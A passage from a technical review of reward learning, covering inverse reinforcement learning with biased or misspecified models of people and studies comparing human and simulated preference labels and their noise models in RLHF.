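The failure of regret training in the new game may be due to fatigue. People trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on summed reward (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale). There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers in the new game already fitted regret better than the summed-reward group's answers fitted summed reward after training. In the original game, people trained on regret agreed more with the rule they had learned than those trained on summed reward did (6.3 against 4.2 out of 7).

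Another experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so regret and the change in expected return could differ. Neither of the new questions significantly shifted answers toward the measure it was designed for. The question designed for the change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead shifted answers significantly toward regret.

The training and question experiments need larger replications. Their statistical tests compared individual answers, but each person gave about 50, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results. The researchers also excluded 33 of 60 people from the original question experiment for poor understanding or inattention. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the summed-reward group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained in the two groups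 may have differed in more than their training.

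## Reward inference from boundedly rational people

Under the regret model, people recognize optimal behavior, but real people plan only a few steps ahead, hold false beliefs and overlook things. Most research on what such people's choices reveal uses demonstrations, in which a person performs a task instead of comparing two clips of it. Some of the findings also apply to comparisons, because a demonstration is a choice among all the ways of doing the task instead of between two.

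### From behavior to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that best explains a person's behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted to model human and animal learning and to give artificial agents a reward to pursue.

The learner needs a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behavior. For each candidate reward, the planner gives the probability of the actions that the person took. Bayes' rule then gives

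P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward).

The usual planner is Boltzmann-rational. In state s it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the action's long-term value, as in the definition of regret. This planner plans perfectly and errs only when choosing. The model has one parameter and gives every action some probability, so a single mistake can't rule out the true reward. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add that assuming near-optimal behavior leads to algorithms that scale to large problems and predict behavior in new situations, two advantages that theories of biased planning lacked until recently.

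### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with other kinds of error. A rational planner computes the value of each state from the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Chan and colleagues changed one part of the equation at a time.

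| Part changed | Simulated bias |
|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann-rational choice |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Prospect bias: large amounts count for less than their size, and losses can weigh more than gains |
| Sum of present and future reward | Attention to the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Three forms of short-sightedness |

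The experiments tested these planners in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The reward function was one of 64 possibilities, and the learner was given the type and exact strength of the person's bias. With 30 observed steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner identified the reward better than it could from a rational person, and optimism gave the best results.

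Chan and colleagues picked the most informative strength of each bias before comparing it with rationality. This choice favors the biases, since many other strengths made inference worse. The second-best planner was the "illusion of control" planner with its bias reversed, so the simulated person treated all possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely.

A driving simulation shows where the extra information comes from. A car had to merge into a lane between two others, and the driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The four possible reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The table shows how much information the behavior revealed about the reward, where ln 4 = 1.386 would identify it completely. The last two columns come from a second inference method. They show how closely the learned reward matched the true one and how well a car using the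 learned reward performed, with 1 as the optimum.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity to true reward | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, but those with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The information figures fit a simple grouping of the rewards by behavior. Splitting four equally likely rewards into two pairs gives ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and separating one from the other three gives 0.562 nats. The result therefore depends on one or two reward functions that make a short-sighted driver behave differently.

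### A two-state example

A case adapted from a proof by Chan and colleagues shows how an error can be informative. A person is always in either a warm room or a cold room. Pressing a green button leads to the warm room, which is worth θ points. Pressing a red button leads to the cold room and takes away 1 point. The learner knows that θ is 1, 2 or 3.

A rational person presses green every time, whatever θ is, so the learner learns nothing about θ from watching. The two buttons differ in value by θ + 1, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 presses red with probability σ(−(θ + 1)). That is 11.9% of the time if θ is 1, 4.7% if it is 2 and 1.8% if it is 3. A few hundred presses would usually identify θ.

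Knowing θ becomes useful in a second building, where pressing green leads to the cold room with no penalty. Pressing red leads to the warm room 40% of the time and otherwise to the cold room with a penalty of 1. Pressing red is therefore worth 0.4θ − 0.6, which is −0.2, 0.2 or 0.6 when θ is 1, 2 or 3. A robot that has watched only a rational person can't tell whether to press red.

The errors help because their frequency depends on the reward. Someone who pressed the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of θ would reveal no more about the reward than the rational person does.

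The learner must also know β. A person with β = 0.5 and θ = 3 presses red 11.9% of the time, and so does a person with β = 1 and θ = 1. A robot that wrongly assumed β = 1 would conclude that θ is 1 and never press red in the second building, losing 0.6 points per turn.

### The cost of a wrong model

Chan and colleagues also had the learner treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This did much more harm than any difference between the biases themselves. In some cases the learner became confident in the wrong reward and did worse than if it had kept its initial beliefs.

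For example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than four steps away. The Boltzmann model does not represent this planning limit, so the learner concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

A roughly correct model avoided much of this damage. In many cases, assuming the right bias at the wrong strength, or mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another (a fixed planning horizon and steep discounting), was better than assuming Boltzmann noise. All of these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers can't assign biases to real people or observe their true rewards.

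*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the model of the person has to be. Its first theorem, which covers tasks with continuous actions such as steering, shows that even a small error in the model can badly distort the inferred reward. For any model, any dataset and any margin, however small, there is a person whose behavior stays within that margin of the model in every state, but for whom the learner infers a reward with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

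The proof constructs a person who is strongly drawn to the exact actions in the dataset, but only if the true reward has a particular value. In one example, an action is any number from 0 to 1, and the person overweights a small region around the observed action by a factor of a billion. If that region is 10^−12 wide, the KL divergence between person and model is only about 0.006. But this person would choose an action in that region about 3 times in 10,000, so the dataset in the example is very unusual. Hong and colleagues agree that such cases are unlikely in practice.

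Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

Here c measures how sharply the loss curves as the reward parameters change, and the divergence is averaged over the states the person visits. The bound holds because, with unlimited data, the fitted reward's loss lies between the lowest loss any model could reach and the assumed model's loss at the true reward. Those two values differ by exactly the KL divergence, so if the loss curves upward by at least c in every direction, the fitted and true rewards can't be far apart. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the bound on the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

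The condition can fail in simple tasks. In a three-by-three grid, Hong and colleagues found a case where moving up is best when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. In this case, the loss has more than one local minimum.

The guarantee can also be too loose to use. For a person who discounts the future too steeply, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (discount error) / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]. One of their tasks has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's discount factor is 0.97, the bound is 500, which rules out almost nothing.

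In all of Hong and colleagues' experiments, reward error rose gradually with the divergence, which is more encouraging than the bound. They simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance in three grids of 32 squares, where moves went astray 30% of the time. They also used Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, with pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

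They then collected landings from ten people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate this group and moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play toward the imitation. The inferred reward was bound to be accurate at the end, where the model matched the program that had generated the data. The evidence is that it improved without sudden jumps before that point. Each experiment inferred only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. With many unknowns, the learner would have more ways to explain a bias as a preference.

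### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) considered learners with unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function they can choose. They proved that a learner assuming perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no misspecification. They also proved that a learner assuming Boltzmann-rational behavior still finds the right optimal policies if the person's best actions are always the most likely ones, however the person otherwise errs.

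Ranking all policies correctly, including the poor ones, is a stricter goal. The Boltzmann model still achieves it if β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. The two-room example is consistent with this, because every value of θ gives the same ranking of policies in the first building. The wrong β did harm only in the second building, and Skalse and Abate show that no standard model guarantees a correct result when the environment's dynamics change.

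None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. A learner that assumes γ = 0.90 can add 0.9K points for entering some state and subtract K points for leaving it on the next step. The two amounts cancel at that discount, so every K fits the behavior equally well. If the true discount is 0.99, passing through the state loses 0.09K points, or 90 points when K is 1,000. A smaller discount error causes the same loss when K is larger.

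Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured the size of such errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. They proved that the error can reach at least 0.5 however small the mistake about the discount or about where actions lead.

Skalse and Abate also criticize how Hong and colleagues measured reward error. Doubling every reward changes no decision but counts as a large error by squared distance, while two nearly flat rewards can be close together and rank policies in opposite orders. But the two groups' conclusions differ mainly because Hong and colleagues' learner was more restricted. It searched for one number in a known formula, so it could not add arbitrary amounts to individual states. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove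 some of their counterexamples, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

### Bias and preference can look the same

A learner could try to infer the bias and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate them. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behavior. Three explanations always fit perfectly:

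- The person rationally pursues a reward for doing exactly what they did.
- The person has no preferences and acts from fixed habits.
- The person wants to avoid everything they did and always picks the worst action.

Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit the new behavior. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, favors the wrong ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The three explanations above need little more than a description of the behavior, while a realistic account of a person also has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

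Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account from one in which the person has the opposite reward and acts against it, because reversing both the reward and how the person pursues it takes only a few extra lines of code. The argument that realistic accounts are complex is informal, but this second result requires only that the programming language can express the reversal briefly.

The same ambiguity affects pairwise labels. B-Pref's Myopic teacher discounts the beginning of a clip, so it prefers clips that end well. A labeler who remembers the whole clip but cares mostly about how it ends would give identical answers. An engineer should correct the first labeler's answers and respect the second's, but can't tell from the labels which one gave them.

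Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake. Chan and colleagues supplied these assumptions in their simulations by giving the learner each person's bias.

### Near-duplicate options

The Boltzmann model can also mispredict people who have no particular bias if some of their options are nearly the same. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both paths are equally good. The model predicts that people choose left half the time. If the right side has three almost identical paths, it predicts that they choose left only a quarter of the time.

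Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model that divides each option's weight by its similarity to all the options, itself included:

P(option) ∝ exp(reward) / total similarity.

Under LESS, three identical paths share the weight of one. Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 77 people, who each chose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. When the right side had three, 41% went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%, and LESS predicted 47.5%. Only 37 people saw the second version, so the standard error is about 8 points. The result is enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but not to establish that LESS is exactly right.

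In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations per model, each model inferred the reward better from demonstrations it had generated, and neither was the safer choice in general.

Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Nobody knew these people's true rewards, so the researchers measured how consistent the inferred reward was when the learner compared the demonstration with different random sets of alternatives. A consistent inference can still be inaccurate. In a task about keeping coffee away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with up to 100 alternatives, and the two were equally consistent with 300 or more. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

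With only two options, LESS and the Boltzmann model are identical, because each option is equally similar to the other and the similarity terms cancel. Pairwise labels therefore avoid this problem, but it arises when a labeler picks the best of several answers. If three of four equally good answers are near-copies, LESS predicts that people choose the distinct one half the time. A Boltzmann model fitted to those choices would overrate the distinct answer by ln 3, or 1.10 points, relative to each of the others.

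### Recent work on biased and inattentive people

Banerjee and colleagues modeled drivers who can't attend to everything. Each simulated driver weighs the benefit of noticing an object against the effort it takes, and may also tend to ignore certain objects. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice drives over icy patches and risks sliding into parked cars. A standard reward learner could wrongly infer that this driver doesn't care about crashing.

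The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover three attention biases from 125 trips by each. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is ten times that for hitting a cone, so drivers attend to parked cars despite the bias, and the bias seldom affects their behavior. The learning algorithm was given the reward and inferred only the biases, which avoids the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

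People's errors can also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modeling imperfect people assume their behavior is fixed, and it infers rewards from people who are still learning.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise labels on questions that tend to mislead people. One question describes a politically active woman named Linda, and most people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller", though it cannot be. Each pair contained a correct answer and an answer that reflected the bias, and the simulated labels favored the biased answer three to one.

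A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such labels scores the biased answer 1.10 points higher. Changing β for all labels only rescales this gap. Horter and colleagues instead set a separate β for each label:

β = σ(k × (t − D)),

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the label reflects a bias, t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls above it. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows when this reverses the order. With labels at three to one, the correct answer comes out ahead if the labels that favor it have more than three times the β of the others.

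Horter and colleagues report that models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often and did not get worse at unrelated tasks. The information that corrects the order comes from the language model's judgment of what counts as a bias and from 20 checked examples of each bias, which the researchers used to correct the detector. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. The method would fail wherever the detector shared the labelers' bias.

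### From a Boltzmann-rational labeler to a biased one

The theorems about demonstrations apply to pairwise labels to different degrees. Mistakes about where actions lead affect labelers who judge by regret, but not those who add up the rewards shown in a clip.

Skalse and Abate's most reassuring result is that, in their setting, the Boltzmann model can fit any pattern of errors exactly by adjusting the reward in each state. This does not hold for a Bradley-Terry model, which has only one score per option and therefore misranked the erratically judged answer in the earlier example.

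Hong and colleagues' bound carries over if the logistic loss curves enough. For a single pair, the curvature is p(1 − p), the factor from the econometrics section. It is 0.197 at a reward gap of 1 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so the same divergence between the labeler and the model allows a squared error about 80 times as large on the easier pair, where the gap is 6.

A method that succeeds with a Boltzmann-rational labeler can average out errors when the labeler is always more likely to choose the better option. It should also work with a biased labeler whose answers are close to the Boltzmann labeler's on the pairs in the dataset. Success with the Boltzmann labeler is no evidence about how the method handles pairs on which the bias makes the labeler more likely to choose the worse option. In a simulation, a researcher can count these pairs by running both labelers on the same dataset.

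## How human labels compare with the simulated ones

Nobody knows people's true reward, so researchers compare human and simulated labelers indirectly. Some train the same methods on both kinds of labels and check whether the ranking of the methods changes. Others ask one person the same question twice, or ask several people the same question, and check whether the answers agree.

### Human and noiseless labels for the same robots

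Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, tested three reward models on labels from a noiseless simulated labeler and on their own labels, which they gave while watching three-second clips. The simplest model scores each step separately, while a recurrent network also takes earlier steps into account. Their own model, Preference Transformer, also uses earlier steps and learns how much weight to give each step. Each dataset had 100 to 1,000 comparisons. The table shows how well the trained agents did on the task's own reward, averaged over eight runs.

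| Tasks | Labels | Separate steps | Recurrent | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Noiseless | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Mazes | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | Noiseless | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Noiseless | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

In the mazes and the arm tasks, the methods rank in the same order with human labels as with noiseless simulated ones. In walking and hopping, the recurrent model does better with noiseless labels and Preference Transformer does better with human ones. The reversal comes entirely from one hopping dataset with only 100 labels, where the recurrent model led 86 to 39 with noiseless labels and trailed 39 to 69 with human labels. On the other three datasets combined, Preference Transformer was ahead with both kinds of labels.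 The eight runs average out random variation in training, but probably not in which 100 pairs the labelers saw.

The size of one method's lead over another also depended on the labeler. In the mazes, Preference Transformer beat the recurrent model by 11 points with noiseless labels and by 25 with human labels.

The human labels followed written rules. Under one rule, a maze robot that had flipped over ranked lower even if it was closer to the goal, whereas the noiseless labeler preferred the closer robot. This kind of disagreement recurs whenever a robot falls, so Bradley-Terry, Thurstone and uniform-flip labelers can't reproduce it, because they pick the option with more reward most of the time. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers could see each clip's total reward on the screen, but in one type of comparison most of them still chose the clip with less reward because the other looked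 clumsy.

### Crowdworkers on the same tasks

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics. They gave the workers five worked examples and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on questions experts had answered. In one driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%, so the dataset is much cleaner than unfiltered crowd labels would be.

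One study compared a standard reward model with a transformer, using three reinforcement learning algorithms and three groups of tasks. The transformer had the higher average in four of the nine combinations of algorithm and task group with noiseless labels, and in eight of the nine with crowd labels. The table shows the results for walking, running and hopping robots.

| Algorithm | Noiseless, standard | Noiseless, transformer | Crowd, standard | Crowd, transformer |
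|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |

The reversal is clearest with TD3BC. Each figure averages only three runs, and the three algorithms share the same labels, so the nine combinations are not independent tests. But the result is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that transformers look better with human labels. In the mazes and the robot hand tasks, IQL still had the highest average whichever labels and reward model it used.

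Agents trained on human labels sometimes earned more of the task's own reward than agents trained on noiseless simulated labels. Crowd labels gave a higher average score on all five Atari games tested, although the margin was large only in Breakout and Qbert. In three driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, compared with 63% with scripted ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripted labels are short-sighted because they reflect only the reward inside the clip, a weakness that regret labelers avoid. If so, some human answers that contradict the summed reward are better than the scripted ones, and counting them as errors would overstate human noise.

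Most later comparisons cover a single method. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The largest drop was on a walking dataset, from 108.1 to 90.8. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found only a small gap between simulated ratings and those of eight people. It also cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

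An, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared several methods using human and scripted labels in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Their own method had the best average with both kinds of labels, but a combination of Preference Transformer and CQL did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. They concluded that the two kinds are not interchangeable.

The benefit of choosing questions may depend more on the labeler. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested methods that select the questions expected to be most informative. With simulated labels, the paper's own method matched or beat its rivals in most tasks. With the crowd labels from *Uni-RLHF*, no method did better with selected questions than with random ones. One possible reason is that people, like Bradley-Terry and Thurstone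 labelers, err mainly on the close pairs that such methods tend to select. Another is that the crowd judged by criteria the reward models could not represent.

### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether people have stable preferences between chatbot answers. It adapted a psychology experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one the person had chosen. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the person's explanation did not mention the switch.

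This 91% is not an error rate for labels, because a labeling platform records the first click and the swap came after it. Participants could no longer see both answers, so some may just have forgotten which one they chose. The experiment suggests that people hold such preferences weakly, and that asking them to justify a choice would rarely reveal a recording mistake.

Wu's participants also agreed with only 56.1% of the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Uniform flips would produce this agreement if all pairs were equally hard and each group were wrong about 33% of the time. But the same agreement would result if 88% of the pairs were toss-ups and nobody erred on the rest, which is closer to Bradley-Terry or Thurstone errors.

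Wu next trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with up to 50% of the labels flipped. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy on test pairs had fallen by only 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%.

Much of this is how the logistic loss normally responds to uniform flips, which shrink the gaps but preserve the order. In a perfectly fitted model, a gap of 2.75 halves at 16% flips and a very small gap halves at 25%. The larger model's 33% lies outside that range, so shrinking can't be the whole explanation. Best-of-n sampling also chose worse answers as flips increased, which shows that some of the order was lost. The test labels are also unreliable, which makes any loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

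Wu also reversed either the 30% of labels with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the close pairs did far more damage. It made the smaller model disagree with its clean version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when clear pairs were reversed and 20% when labels were flipped at random. Yet Gao, Alon and Metzler found that uniform flips, Bradley-Terry errors and normal errors did similar harm at equal rates. The results probably differ because Wu reversed every close pair instead of guessing, like the margin labeler that RIME failed to handle.

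### Answers without an opinion

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotators have no preference to report but answer anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative, and answer differently the next time. One annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

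One sign of inconsistency is the same person rating two similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. Some PluriHarms prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the ratings for those differed by more than 30 points.

An annotator who has no opinion on a question and answers at random behaves like a Boltzmann-rational labeler with β = 0 on that question. Given enough such answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a reward gap of zero between the two responses, which does little harm. A uniform-flip labeler has the same error rate on every question, so it can't imitate people who guess on some questions and answer others reliably.

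More worryingly, Ghafouri and colleagues found that more inconsistent annotators tended to be more lenient. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent people really are too lenient, collecting more labels won't correct the average, and none of the three standard noise models would reproduce the bias.

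But part of this link may be an artifact of the scale, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Majorities can also change by chance when fewer people vote. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model. They argue that a richer noise model would not be enough, because it would treat a missing opinion, a badly worded question and a real but weak preference as degrees of the same thing.

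### What published error rates measure

Experimenters often justify a simulated error rate by citing a published estimate for real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, 48% in SHP and 3.6% in HelpSteer, all of which have human labels. If a simulated labeler had 39% uniform flips, its answers on close pairs would carry only about 5% as much information as answers with no flips.

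These estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict about half the labels even if every label were correct. An estimate near 48% may therefore reflect a weak classifier more than careless labeling.

The format of the data may also explain much of the difference between 39% and 3.6%. The paper counts 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu reports. This suggests that the classifier judged answers one at a time and treated "chosen" as good and "rejected" as bad. But the annotators said only that one answer was better than the other. If both answers are poor, the chosen one still gets a "good" label, which an accurate classifier would contradict even though the annotator made no mistake. HelpSteer avoids this problem because its annotators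 rated single answers.

The common claim that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy comes from figures that Gao, Alon and Metzler collected from earlier papers. Those figures measure disagreement between labelers and some reference, such as experts. On one benchmark, crowdworkers' noise rates ran from 19% to 37%. When two people both make mistakes, they disagree with each other more often than either is wrong. This applies to the agreement rates that Coste and colleagues cited. People with different tastes can also disagree without either being wrong. A reward model is a still weaker reference, because one that judges 75% of pairs correctly will contradict 25% of perfect labels.

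### Errors on close and easy pairs

A direct test would be to ask the same people about the same pairs many times and fit each noise model to their answers. None of the studies described here did this, but several offer partial evidence.

People seem to make fewer errors as the gap between two answers grows. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They chose the same side 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". If errors are independent and nobody switched to a tie, these figures imply error rates of about 15% and 29%. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone labelers would produce such a difference, while uniform flips would give equal rates. But even with equal rates, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in six, so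 uniform flips at 20% also fit the data. Distinguishing the two explanations reliably would take about 150 repeats each of "much better" and "slightly better" comparisons.

Ties also suggest that people disagree mainly about close pairs. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five annotators were between a tie and a definite choice. When two annotators both picked a side, they usually picked the same one. Uniform flips would make annotators pick opposite sides as often on clear pairs as on close ones.

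Annotators make some errors even on pairs that look easy. Ghafouri and colleagues picked four pairs of PluriHarms prompts in which one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful. In 8% of cases, an annotator's ratings put the pair in the wrong order by more than 15 points. A Bradley-Terry labeler would almost never do this if the true gap were large. Adding a small chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did when fitting their reward model, allows for such mistakes.

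Collecting several labels per pair can also distinguish the noise models, but three labels are not enough. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. That rate fits two accounts. Either each expert erred on 17% of equally hard pairs, or 57% of the pairs were toss-ups and the rest were certain. Both accounts predict the same share of unanimous votes among three experts, but with a fourth, two-against-two splits would occur on 12% of pairs under the first account and 21% under the second.

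The reason experts disagree affects how accurate a reward model could be. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on accuracy, which is correct if the disagreement comes from toss-ups. But if all pairs are equally hard, a model that always picked the better report would match a randomly chosen expert 83% of the time.

People and topics also differ in consistency, so one β for everyone is unrealistic. The experts agreed more about law than about the arts. They may have judged the arts less carefully, seen smaller differences in quality or had different tastes, and these labels aren't enough to tell which. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators, so developers can't easily screen for careful ones. Average preferences are easier to measure consistently. *LLMAdBench* (2026) repeatedly split its human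 data on advertising in chatbot answers into random halves, and the preferences estimated from the two halves had a reliability of about 0.97. However, a bias shared by both halves would not lower that figure.

Cycles are another possible test. When three options have large gaps between them, uniform flips still produce cycles, while Bradley-Terry and Thurstone errors almost never do. But people can produce cycles without making mistakes. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives the example of an annotator who judges two pairs of sentences by grammar and the third by fluency.

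Hamilton, Tawn and Firth note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that Bradley-Terry and Thurstone fits are usually very similar. Finding out whether the human curve levels off below 100% would therefore be more useful than choosing between the two. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) offers a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a more flexible curve, which could help if researchers had enough repeated answers on easy pairs.
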